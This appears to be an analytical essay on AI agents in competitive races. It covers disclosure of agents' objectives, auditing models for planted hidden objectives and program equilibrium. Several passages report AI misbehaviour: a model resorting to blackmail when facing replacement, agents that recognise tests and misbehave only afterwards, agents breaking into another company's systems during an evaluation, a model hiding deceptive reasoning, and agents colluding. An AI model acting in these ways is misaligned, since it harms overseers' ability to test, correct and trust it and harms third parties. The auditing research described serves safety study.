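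The level of effort depends mainly on who bears its cost. An owner who covers the cost and can pay the manager a fixed salary can make the manager as aggressive as it likes. A principal who has to motivate a delegate with a share of the prize gets much less effort, which also weakens the strategic effect. The delegates also earn a surplus. In the equal contest for a prize of 100, each expects to earn 8.3 after the cost of her effort, although she would have accepted a contract worth nothing. Competition among would-be delegates does not remove this surplus, because a smaller bonus would also reduce effort.

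In Baik and Kim's contest, delegation reduces total effort whether contracts are hidden or visible. They warn against treating the contest as a version of price competition on that basis, because the two contestants do not both regard effort as a strategic complement. Most of the reduction occurs because the delegates have only a partial stake in the prize, so it disappears when the delegate is an AI agent that works without pay.

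A developer may be in several of these situations at once, which makes it harder to decide whether to publish its agents' objectives. Its agents might compete with one roughly equal rival for a government contract, with four others for a research result, and with everyone on the price of access. Publishing the objectives would not change total effort in the first competition and would intensify the second. The effect on the third would depend on whether the agents mainly chose prices or capacity.

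### Effort that does harm

In all these contests, extra effort is wasteful but otherwise harmless. If a faster AI race also raises the chance of an accident that hurts both developers, a developer whose rival slows down gets a lower risk of an accident as well as better odds of winning.

Suppose that, in the contest with AI agents, every unit of total effort also causes each developer 0.1 in expected damage, whoever exerts it. As before, this is a new calculation. With hidden contracts and values of 5 and 1, each developer trains its agent to value winning at the true amount divided by 1.1, and total effort falls from 0.833 to 0.758. With visible contracts and a cap of 5, the favourite stays at the cap, but the underdog now keeps total effort down to 0.25 instead of 0.5. It does so because training its own agent to value winning less also lowers the effort of the favourite's agent, which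 reduces the damage to the underdog. Visible contracts therefore reduce total effort by two thirds, compared with two fifths without the harm. Equal rivals, if they behave symmetrically, still exert the same effort with hidden and visible contracts.

That result assumes that harm rises in proportion to effort and that nobody can go faster by being careless. The second is the doubtful one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both states, while the precautions in a pause slow a state down. The model has no agents or contracts because the states choose for themselves, but it does let competitors trade safety for speed.

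Both states pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they are evenly matched and fear it less. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of catching up. In the contest, by contrast, the underdog backs down. An underdog that can gain speed by giving up safety may have good reason to train a reckless agent, and a favourite that sees the agent's objective has little reason to relax.

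## What rivals can see of an AI agent's objective

A rival may know an AI agent's incentive contract exactly, see it with error, see it with some probability, or never see it. For AI products that companies sell, seeing it with error is probably the closest case. For agents that a developer uses only internally, such as those that help with its own research, never seeing it is closer.

A rival would have full visibility of an agent's objective only if it knew the stated objective, the training reward and the resulting behaviour, and knew that the developer had changed nothing since. Suppose a developer announces that its coding agents' only objective is the quality of their work. A rival can read the announcement but cannot tell whether training also rewarded the number of tasks finished, whether the agents learned to hurry anyway, or whether the developer has since retrained them.

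### What developers publish

OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution", both long descriptions of how the company wants its models to behave. These documents give a rival a fair idea of the developer's intentions, but not of how much weight training puts on each aim. In the output example, an owner could truthfully describe a manager's objective as "profit and sales" whether α was 0.4 or 0.9, although the manager would produce quite different amounts in the two cases. Anthropic states that its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a rival can't assume that an agent built for internal research follows the published document.

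*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then contest the results. One indicator covers whether a company discloses every stage of a model's development, and another whether it describes each stage's learning objective. Only about half of the companies disclosed this information. Even those companies may have revealed little about incentives, because a company could earn the point for learning objectives by clearly describing what a stage of training did, without publishing the reward function.

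The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency because the test also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only 9 stayed the same, and several of the others became stricter. The drop in disclosure of training stages and objectives is more reliable, since those indicators changed little. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The 2025 scores cover models current in May of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so practices may have changed since.

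IBM was the exception. It scored 95 and earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM was also the only company to release code that lets outsiders train and run the model. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation reflects companies' choices, since nothing prevents a company from being very transparent. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses that want assurances about the models they buy. Large frontier developers disclose less, perhaps because they regard their training methods and computing resources as a competitive advantage.

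Companies did better on publishing rules for their models' behaviour, averaging 67%. One of the four points in this group was for publishing the default system prompt in at least one distribution channel. Rivals can read a published prompt word for word, so it is the easiest part of the contract to observe. But a company can publish the prompt for its public chatbot and keep the prompts for its other products private. The prompt is also the easiest part for the developer to change.

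Developers also release system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests and can be surprisingly frank. The card for Claude 4 Opus reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases when it believed another model was about to replace it (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). But only 4 of the 13 companies in the Index evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's. A test for blackmail also reveals little about whether an agent would cut prices or skip checks to beat a competitor.

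### Testing a rival's products

A rival can learn more by using the product. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did especially well on some subsets of the scheming tests and especially badly on others. Competitors can therefore learn about each other's agents through testing, at least when both cooperate.

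Rivals may not keep that access for long. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. By the time the two companies published their results, each had released a newer model that the tests did not cover.

Even a long series of clean test results can mislead a rival. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, an assistant that passed 1,000 tests would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. But a misaligned assistant that recognises tests can behave well in all of them and misbehave only afterwards. Both kinds would then pass every test, so the chance of misalignment would still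 be 50%.

A developer could also create this problem deliberately. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update. In an unequal contest, the underdog gains from looking harmless, so it would want its agents to seem relaxed wherever a rival might test them, while the favourite would want its agents to seem aggressive. A sensible rival would therefore discount how relaxed or aggressive the agents seemed in its tests.

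Honest tests have limits too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results vary more for systems of several agents than for a single model. Agents competing in a race would form such a system, so they would be harder to test.

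### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have measured how often auditors can find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its reward was calculated and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, which also discovered it.

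In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) Meta has released. They gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the behaviour per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

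| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Share of runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers that the model had to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

The tools in the last three rows relied on a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Success also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then gone through training that penalised confessions.

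A rival with ordinary access is roughly in the position of the investigator that had only chat access, which failed almost two thirds of the time despite having ten guesses. The test in the earlier example of noisy observation was right 95% of the time, but the two are not directly comparable because that test only had to distinguish between two known possibilities. A rival that suspects aggression also starts with a hypothesis, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking an explanation was easier than coming up with one. Their investigator often saw relevant evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. It was also Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available by October 2026.

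A rival has to estimate how aggressive an agent is, which is harder than noticing that it flatters people. The aggression might also appear only against particular competitors. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat. When it could make the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue.

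Open weights make this kind of search easier. A rival that downloads a model can feed it any text and examine its internal workings, and the developer cannot withdraw or secretly alter that copy. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to isolate planted behaviours by comparing a model's weights before and after additional training. In AuditBench, though, tools that examined internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools, so the main advantage of open weights may be the freedom to prompt a model in unusual ways. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops over the whole of training.

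Open weights do not reveal the reward used to train them, and a developer can release one model while using another internally. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights but scored in the bottom half of the Transparency Index.

### Agents that stay inside the company

A rival can't buy access to an agent that another developer uses only for its own research. This gap is serious because such agents could determine how quickly the developer reaches its next model. The rival can observe how often the developer releases models, whom it hires and how many chips it buys, but a cautious developer with a large budget may look much like a reckless one with a small budget. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer are among the few companies in the Index that disclose how they divide computing power among their teams. These disclosures help a rival estimate the scale of the effort but don't show what the agents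 are trying to maximise.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than rivals can. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic produced in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Rivals can read METR's conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

Employees who move to a competitor may know exactly what their former employer rewarded its agents for, up to the day they left. Trade-secret law limits what they can pass on, but they still know that a certain approach exists. Documents also leak. Both channels resemble the case in which a rival sees the true contract with some probability, provided it can tell real information from rumors and forgeries.

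Developers try to keep the probability of a leak low. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, as CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. In the output example, a 10% chance that the contracts become public supported a cost discount of only 0.66, compared with 6 under full visibility, so occasional leaks would have little strategic effect.

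### What the law makes public

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to write down its agents' incentive contract. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, including what the model is designed to optimise for. But developers provide this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the office must keep it confidential. The public receives a summary of the training data instead.

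Wan and colleagues write that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers of these models. An accompanying Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation. When the Index came out in December 2025, seven of its 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were among those that had not signed.

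California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes more information public, but it focuses on catastrophic risk rather than agents' objectives. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries cover the agents rivals know least about, but the Act exempts the summaries from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act will likewise require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

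A rival would therefore learn about a competitor's safety procedures from these laws, but very little about what the competitor's agents are rewarded for. Regulators could learn more, and a regulator that had checked a developer's objective could in principle vouch for it publicly, but none of these laws creates a procedure for doing so.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

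Anthropic has since named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic also says it is giving a METR team employee-like access and is in early talks with several other organisations. OpenAI had not announced any embedded evaluators by early October, but said it was "actively finalizing contracts".

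Nobody has settled what the evaluators may see, what they must report or who should fund them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A rival has the same reason to worry as the public, since it would gain little assurance from a firm that depends on the developer for other work.

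Still, an embedded evaluator is the only source that could check everything a rival needs to know. It could compare the published objective with the training reward, observe the resulting agents and notice later changes. But the pledges are about safety, so an evaluator might have no reason to investigate how much an agent values market share. It might also lack permission to publish what it finds. If it published only a general judgement that the agents were safe, rivals would learn little about the agents' incentives.

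### When a true statement goes out of date

A developer that has truthfully disclosed its agent's objective can still secretly change it by retraining the agent. In AuditBench, one way of planting a behaviour in a model used only 6,000 conversations, half of which were ordinary ones meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. A second round of training then taught the model to conceal what it had learned. A large developer could do the same at little cost, and outsiders might not notice.

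All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish change logs for their models, but each company decides what its log contains. Six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose a protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones. Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may struggle to tell what has changed or whether they are using the right version. A competitor would find it even harder to work out whether an agent's incentives have changed.

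In the output example, the owner that announced a discount of 7.5 and secretly dropped it earned about 14.1 more than the 112.5 it would have earned by keeping the discount. Suppose an auditor catches such a change with probability q and the owner then pays a fine. The owner keeps its word only if q times the fine is more than about 14.1.

With AuditBench's 35.5% success rate for chat alone, the fine would have to be about 40. It would have to be about 24 at the best tool's rate of 58%, and about 63, more than half of the honest profit, at the 22.2% rate for the hardest models. These rates come from a different task, and the calculation assumes that auditors never accuse an honest developer. But it shows that a weak audit can still support a commitment if the penalty is large enough. An audit done only before the retraining could not catch it, so no fine would be enough.

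### Objectives that nobody chose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide describes the agents as trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR's August 2026 report concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had intended neither goal, and even investigators who had examined the agents' reasoning could not be sure of their motive.

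In July, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate such cases and what access they might need. According to Tom's Guide, METR's approach involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A competitor would rarely get any of this access, so even if a developer fully disclosed its agent's reward function, the competitor would still have an imperfect view of the agent's objective.

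Unintended objectives also complicate the claim that retraining is easy. Kovařík and colleagues cite evidence that known safety methods typically fail to remove misalignment once it has developed. They also describe a case in which OpenAI penalised o3 for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while keeping the behaviour. An aggressive tendency may therefore be easy to add to an agent but difficult to remove reliably.

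A developer could gain some commitment power by accident if rivals know that its agents are reckless and that it cannot quickly fix them. Rivals then have reason to expect reckless competition even if the developer promises otherwise. A public incident may be more convincing than an announcement, because few developers would stage something so embarrassing. But the commitment lasts only until the developer replaces the model, and it may bind the developer to behavior it never wanted.

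### Evidence that would settle the case

To make its agents' incentives fully visible, a developer would have to publish the actual weights in their reward functions, and an evaluator with access to training would have to confirm them. Rivals would also need a way to verify that the agents in use are the ones the evaluator examined. They would still be uncertain about what the agents had learned, so the developer would need good evidence that agents trained on such a reward compete as expected.

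For the second case, the most useful evidence would come from a version of AuditBench designed around competition. Researchers could train agents with several different incentive weights, including some with no distortion, and ask auditors to estimate the weights using only a rival's normal access. This would measure how often auditors mistake an honest agent for an aggressive one and how often they miss real aggression. If the estimates were mostly accurate, Bagwell's argument and the replies to it would apply to the remaining errors. If they were no better than guesses, the contracts would effectively be hidden.

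The third case requires evidence about leaks, such as how often authentic reward functions or internal instructions reach competitors and how long they remain accurate. Court cases over trade secrets might provide examples, though they would tend to miss leaks that nobody discovered.

Developers' own planning documents would be the best evidence that agents' objectives are hidden from rivals. If a developer routinely forecasts how fast its rivals will move without considering what their agents are rewarded for, or if learning about those rewards doesn't improve its forecasts, then a rival cannot expect to influence it by changing its agents' objectives. If the developer changes its plans after learning what a rival's agents are rewarded for, the objectives are at least partly visible, even if the public knows little about them.

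## When agents learn from play or read each other's code

A rival can sometimes react to an agent's incentives without seeing them. In the older models each agent acts once, so a hidden bonus for sales cannot affect a rival's choice. Software agents that set prices or bid for advertising act thousands of times and adjust to what their opponents do, so they react to the behaviour that a hidden incentive produces, even if nobody on their side knows the incentive exists. Agents might also read one another's code and learn more than they would from a visible contract, because code can show how an agent would respond to each possible opponent.

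### Learning from a rival's moves

In the output example, two ordinary firms each make 10 units and earn 100. Suppose they compete every day, and each agent chooses the output that would have been best against the other's output the day before. The first owner then secretly gives its agent a cost discount of 7.5, the amount that worked best for a lone owner with a visible contract.

| Day | First firm's output | Rival's output | First owner's profit |
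|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.75 | 10 | 85.9 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 8.13 | 111.7 |
| 3 | 14.69 | 8.13 | 105.6 |
| Eventually | 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

The secret discount reduces the owner's earnings by 14.1 on the first day. By the end of the third day, the owner has earned more in total than it would have without the discount, and the rival's agent has backed down without seeing the contract. Katz's neutrality result does not rule this out. It assumes that each side best-responds to the other's whole strategy, but the rival's agent here follows a fixed rule.

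When the agents compete every day, an owner also has less reason to drop the discount later. If it does so once the rival is making 7.5, it earns 126.6 that day. But the rival's agent then raises its output again, and by the fourth day the owner has earned less in total than if it had kept the discount.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved a more general version of this in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). Their agents minimise regret, the gap between what an agent has earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Each user tells their own agent something about their situation, such as their production cost. The agents then play each other repeatedly and see only each other's past actions.

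In one of the paper's examples, the price is 1 minus total output and both firms have a unit cost of 1/2. If both users tell their agents the truth, each firm earns 1/36. If one user instead reports a cost of 3/8, its profit rises to 1/32, because its agent overproduces and the other agent learns to produce less. When both users misreport in their own interest, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50. These profits, multiplied by 3,600, are the 100, 112.5 and 72 of the earlier example with visible contracts, because it is the same game in different units.

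So learning can undo the effect of secrecy. Hiding the contracts cut total output from 24 to 20 when agents acted once, but output stays at 24 with these learning agents. The same reasoning extends to the contest between developers that value winning at 5 and 1. If their agents learn to play the equilibrium for their objectives, total effort is 0.5 whether or not those objectives are secret, and the underdog can get the favourite's agent to reduce its effort by keeping its own effort low for long enough.

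Misreporting does not always make competition fiercer. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one user's agent chooses between up and down while the other user's agent chooses between left and right. Down gives the first user 2 against left and 4 against right, in each case 1 more than up. If both users report truthfully, their agents settle on down and left, which gives the first user 2. But if the first user greatly exaggerates the value of the up-left outcome, its agent plays up about half the time, the other agent learns to play right, and the first user's average payoff approaches 3.5. When both users misreport as well as they can, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than they would by telling the truth.

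In a third class of games, one side always wants to match the other's move and the other side wants to mismatch. Either user can gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport optimally, they get the same payoffs as in honest play. In output competition, however, a firm with lower costs can sometimes exaggerate its advantage enough to drive the other firm out of the market.

### Choosing how fast an algorithm learns

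The firms in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* choose how quickly their algorithms learn but don't change the algorithms' objectives. The paper's numerical example is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Second firm prices high | Second firm prices low |
|---|---|---|
| First firm prices high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| First firm prices low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

A firm gains 1 by pricing low against a high-priced rival and 2 by pricing low against a low-priced one. Let x be the probability that the first algorithm prices high, and y the probability that the second does. The first firm's expected gain from pricing low is then 2 − y. Each algorithm follows the gradient, meaning that it shifts its probability in whichever direction raises its current profit, and it shifts faster when there is more to gain:

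rate of change of x = −(γ₁/2)(2 − y)

rate of change of y = −(γ₂/2)(2 − x)

The firms choose the learning rates γ₁ and γ₂. Whatever they choose, both probabilities fall to zero and the market ends up with low prices. But the firms also care about their profits along the way, and they discount later profits.

A faster algorithm starts undercutting its rival sooner, which is profitable. But as x falls, 2 − x rises, so the rival's algorithm also cuts its prices faster. If both start with a 90% probability of pricing high, the discount rate is 1 and the rival's learning rate is 1, the first firm does best with a learning rate of about 0.908. The rival has the same reason to slow down, and each firm's rate is the best response to the other's when both are about 0.479.

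Solving the equations with equal rates of 1 shows that high prices disappear after 1.2 units of time and each firm's discounted profit is about 2.5. With equal rates of 0.479, high prices last for 2.5 units and the profit rises to about 4.3. The paper proves that the equilibrium rate is proportional to the discount rate, so patient firms choose slower algorithms. This makes the eventual return to low prices less reassuring, because in this example it would take about 50 years for firms that discount the future at 5% a year and about five years for firms that discount it at 50%.

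The result depends on prices being strategic complements. Suppose a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earned 10 instead of 9, and the rival lost 2 instead of 3. Cutting its price would then gain a firm 2 against a high price but only 1 against a low one, making prices strategic substitutes. A firm that cut its prices quickly would reduce its rival's gain from doing the same, and so slow the rival down. Each firm would want to learn faster whatever the other's rate, so there would be no equilibrium unless learning rates were capped, in which case both firms would choose the maximum. With strategic complements, moderate rates can be an equilibrium, but only for some payoffs and starting prices.

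Both firms choose their rates once, before play, and neither observes the other's choice. As in any Nash equilibrium, each must guess the other's rate correctly, and the model does not explain how. The algorithms don't depend on this guess, because they respond to the rival's current probability of pricing high. A firm that secretly changed its rate would still change its rival's path. Competition stays soft for a long time even though the rates are hidden, whereas hiding the contracts restored ordinary competition in the earlier price example, where managers acted once.

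The model gives each algorithm the probability behind its rival's prices, which a real algorithm would have to estimate from the prices themselves. It also fixes each learning rate permanently. The paper reports that firms near a stable equilibrium always prefer to learn faster, so a firm that could retune its algorithm would probably speed it up as prices approached the low level. A race to one prize may leave even less room for restraint, because related work that the paper describes as ongoing finds that firms in zero-sum games always want to learn faster.

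### How much learning a race allows

Kolumbus and Nisan's theorems describe average payoffs in the long run. In their simulation of 50,000 rounds, the agents' behaviour never settled, but its average came within about half a percentage point of the equilibrium. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Agents that reprice a service every minute would reach 50,000 rounds in five weeks. Two developers that each release a model every three months would play only 20 rounds in five years, and the error would be around 50 times as large.

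The agents must also see what their opponents did. This is realistic for prices but not for a company's internal research, which rivals may learn about only when the company publishes or applies for a patent. Learning from play therefore fits competition to sell AI services much better than competition to invent them.

Even with enough rounds and enough information, a rival may refuse to adapt. If the rival in the output example fixes its agent's output at 10, the aggressive firm keeps making 13.75 and earning 85.9. The rival earns 62.5, more than the 56.25 it would eventually earn with an agent that cuts its output. A rival that understands this has a reason to replace its adaptive agent with one that doesn't adapt, and the aggressive firm then has a reason to give up the discount. Kolumbus and Nisan's results depend largely on the restriction that users can change what they tell their agents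 but not the algorithm.

Behaviour can also mislead a rival trying to infer the incentive behind it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding for themselves does best by bidding their true value. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) simulates such auctions between two learning agents with values of 1 and 0.5. The agent with the higher value nearly always wins, and it pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. A user can gain by exaggerating their value to their agent. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, users of these agents prefer to tell the truth. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, finds the reverse for an agent that bids whatever value it receives. An honest user of one algorithm and a dishonest user of another can therefore produce the same bids.

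Dube also shows that users may exaggerate for reasons other than intimidating rivals. A user's gain from misreporting to a fixed agent is how much better the user does under the best action that any report could produce than under the action that an honest report produces. Dube tested this on 25 commercial language models, each bidding for a client in a first-price auction against a competing bid drawn at random from 0 to 300. Without telling the models, Dube reduced every bid above 40 by 60% of the excess.

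A client that values the item at 200 should bid 100. Most of the models bid 100 when the client reported its value honestly, but the cap cut the bid to 64, which lowered the client's expected gain from 33.3 to 29.0. Reporting a value of 380 would bring the bid back to 100. Clients of all 25 models could gain by exaggerating. Dube imposed the cap, so the experiment does not measure any company's real safeguards. But a rival that discovered inflated instructions in such a system could easily mistake them for aggression when they were only correcting for the cap.

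### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the others as text before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and that player does worse, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

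A similar program could limit the output race. It would produce 7.5 if the other program was identical and 10 otherwise. If both developers submitted it, each would earn 112.5, and total output would be 15, less than under either hidden or visible contracts. A developer that submitted a different program instead could earn at most 100. The incentive weights in the earlier models could not achieve this, because each owner's contract rewarded the manager for profit and sales but did not depend on the other firm's contract.

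Customers may not welcome this restraint. In the earlier price example, a program could set a margin of 33 when it faced a copy of itself and 22 otherwise. If both firms used it, each would earn 544.5 instead of 484, and total sales would fall from 44 to 33. Firms already use a crude version of this when they promise to match a competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

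Readable programs can also commit developers to aggression. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it to. For example, two developers could each submit a program that makes 12 if the other program is identical and 30 otherwise. Each would earn 72. Neither could gain by switching programs alone, because making 30 wipes out the margin and the developer that switched would earn nothing. The program can also contain different instructions for the two players, such as making 15 for the first and 7.5 for the second. Readable code therefore makes more outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one occurs.

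Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text, so one extra space would make two cooperative programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent's move against it and copies that move. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If the probability is 5%, two such programs go through an average of 20 levels of simulation before one stops.

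With three players, each simulation has to simulate two opponents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that each simulation therefore starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Programs that work for two developers may need a different design for a race among five.

Other programs look for proofs about their opponents. One defects unless it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, which is surprising because each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives several surprising results like this, including some where programs unexpectedly defect, and argues that game theory is still poorly equipped to predict what fully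 transparent agents will do.

Agents will more often have partial knowledge of each other than complete knowledge. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give each program a belief about its opponent, which can range from complete knowledge to none. With complete knowledge, the model matches Tennenholtz's, and with none, each player in effect just chooses an action. In their computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could support and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents that should be checking each other could collude instead.

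### Showing a secret on conditions

A developer might be willing to prove that its agents are not aggressive if the proof did not also expose its training methods. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse this kind of problem with an example about war. One country offers to split territory with another. The second country knows whether its army is strong, and it also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point, which the first country could then attack.

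A numerical example shows why war can follow. The territory is worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The second country wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and the first country thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is strong. A weak country accepts any share of at least 0.3, while a strong one needs at least 0.7. Offering 0.3 risks war but gives the first country 0.58 on average, while the safe offer of 0.7 gives it only 0.3. It therefore offers 0.3, and if the second country is strong, they fight. Both would then have preferred any peaceful split that gave the second country between 0.7 and 0.9.

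Allowing inspections is not enough, because a strong country that proved its strength would expose its weak point and get an offer of 0.7, which is no better for it than war. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side can instead submit a device that reads the other side's device before disclosing anything. The second country's device would reveal everything only to a device bound to accept a certain split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it would keep the secret and fight if necessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could secure even if the other tried to punish it.

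They also give a version based on Oesterheld's program, which doesn't require the two programs to be identical. It occasionally cooperates unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit it slightly. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and no player can earn more than 100, an opponent gains at most about 2 by cheating.

A developer's private information could be a reward function, and its weak point could be the research methods visible in the same code. A device could reveal the reward function only to a rival whose own agents had to slow down in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that present AI systems cannot do this. A rival may learn the secret by reading the code that is supposed to protect it. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box that erases its contents if a copy tries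 to send out something the other side withheld. A neural network's commitments may also lie in billions of numbers that no rival can interpret. Developers would probably have to design their agents together for this purpose, which competitors in a race may be unwilling to do.

### An AI that cannot defect

A much simpler way to commit is to use an AI that lacks the aggressive option. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies people who send AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with strangers. Each person chooses between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can also defect. Each can see which kind the other chose.

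In the paper's numerical example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 and will cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type another person is. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With the AI, some cooperation occurs whenever they make up more than a sixth.

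Suppose conditional cooperators make up a third of the population. In equilibrium, 60% of them choose the moral AI, and the rest cooperate when they meet one. The constraint has value because opponents can see it and some of them behave differently as a result. If people could see each other's choice only half the time, the minimum share of conditional cooperators would rise from a sixth to a third, and nobody in this population would choose the moral AI. If instead the AI let its user defect 10% of the time, opponents would still respond to the label, and the minimum share would fall slightly, to about 15.5%.

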